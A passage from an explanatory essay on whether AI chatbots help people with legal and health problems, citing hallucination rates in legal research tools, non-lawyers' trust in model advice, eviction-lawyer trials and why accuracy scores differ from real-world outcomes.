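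Specialist products have had the same fault. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools sold to lawyers and found that they gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Newer tools probably do better. Citations also matter less to most people without a lawyer than these cases suggest. A tenant who answers an eviction claim on a standard form has to state facts and tick defences, and may need no case law. She is in more danger from missing a deadline or choosing the wrong defence, and no opposing lawyer will point out those mistakes to her.

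People may also trust legal software too readily. In experiments with 288 non-lawyers, Schneiders and colleagues found that participants who didn't know where advice had come from were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. This willingness would increase both the benefit of a good legal chatbot and the harm from a bad one. In the Oxford health study, by contrast, people often ignored correct suggestions.

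Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which some people used AI for a real legal problem and others managed alone. In trials of human lawyers, James Greiner of Harvard and his colleagues randomly offered some tenants facing eviction a lawyer for the whole case, while the others got only limited help. In one Massachusetts court, about two thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, against about one third of the others. In another Massachusetts court, there was no significant difference. If the benefit of a real lawyer varies that much between two courts in the same state, a chatbot could easily help tenants in one court and do nothing for them in another.

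### From accuracy to results

The eye software had better results for people than the Oxford study's chatbots did, although a regulator who ranked the systems by accuracy would put the chatbots first. The chatbots identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when they worked alone, but their users named the right condition less often than people with a search engine. The eye software's figure was 85.7%, yet in the worked example it got more than twice as many people with disease to a specialist as referral did.

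An accuracy score doesn't measure whether people use the system, whether they act on a correct answer, or how they would have managed without it, and these three things decided those results. In the example, a young person with disease has about a 55% chance of reaching a specialist with the AI (100% × 85.7% × 64%) and about a 21% chance with referral (22% × 95%). The Oxford researchers measured the same steps for health advice, and most of the loss came between the model's knowledge and the user's decision. The Legal Services Corporation's figures suggest that many people would have a use for a legal chatbot, but nobody has measured how often they would act correctly on its answers or how they fare alone.
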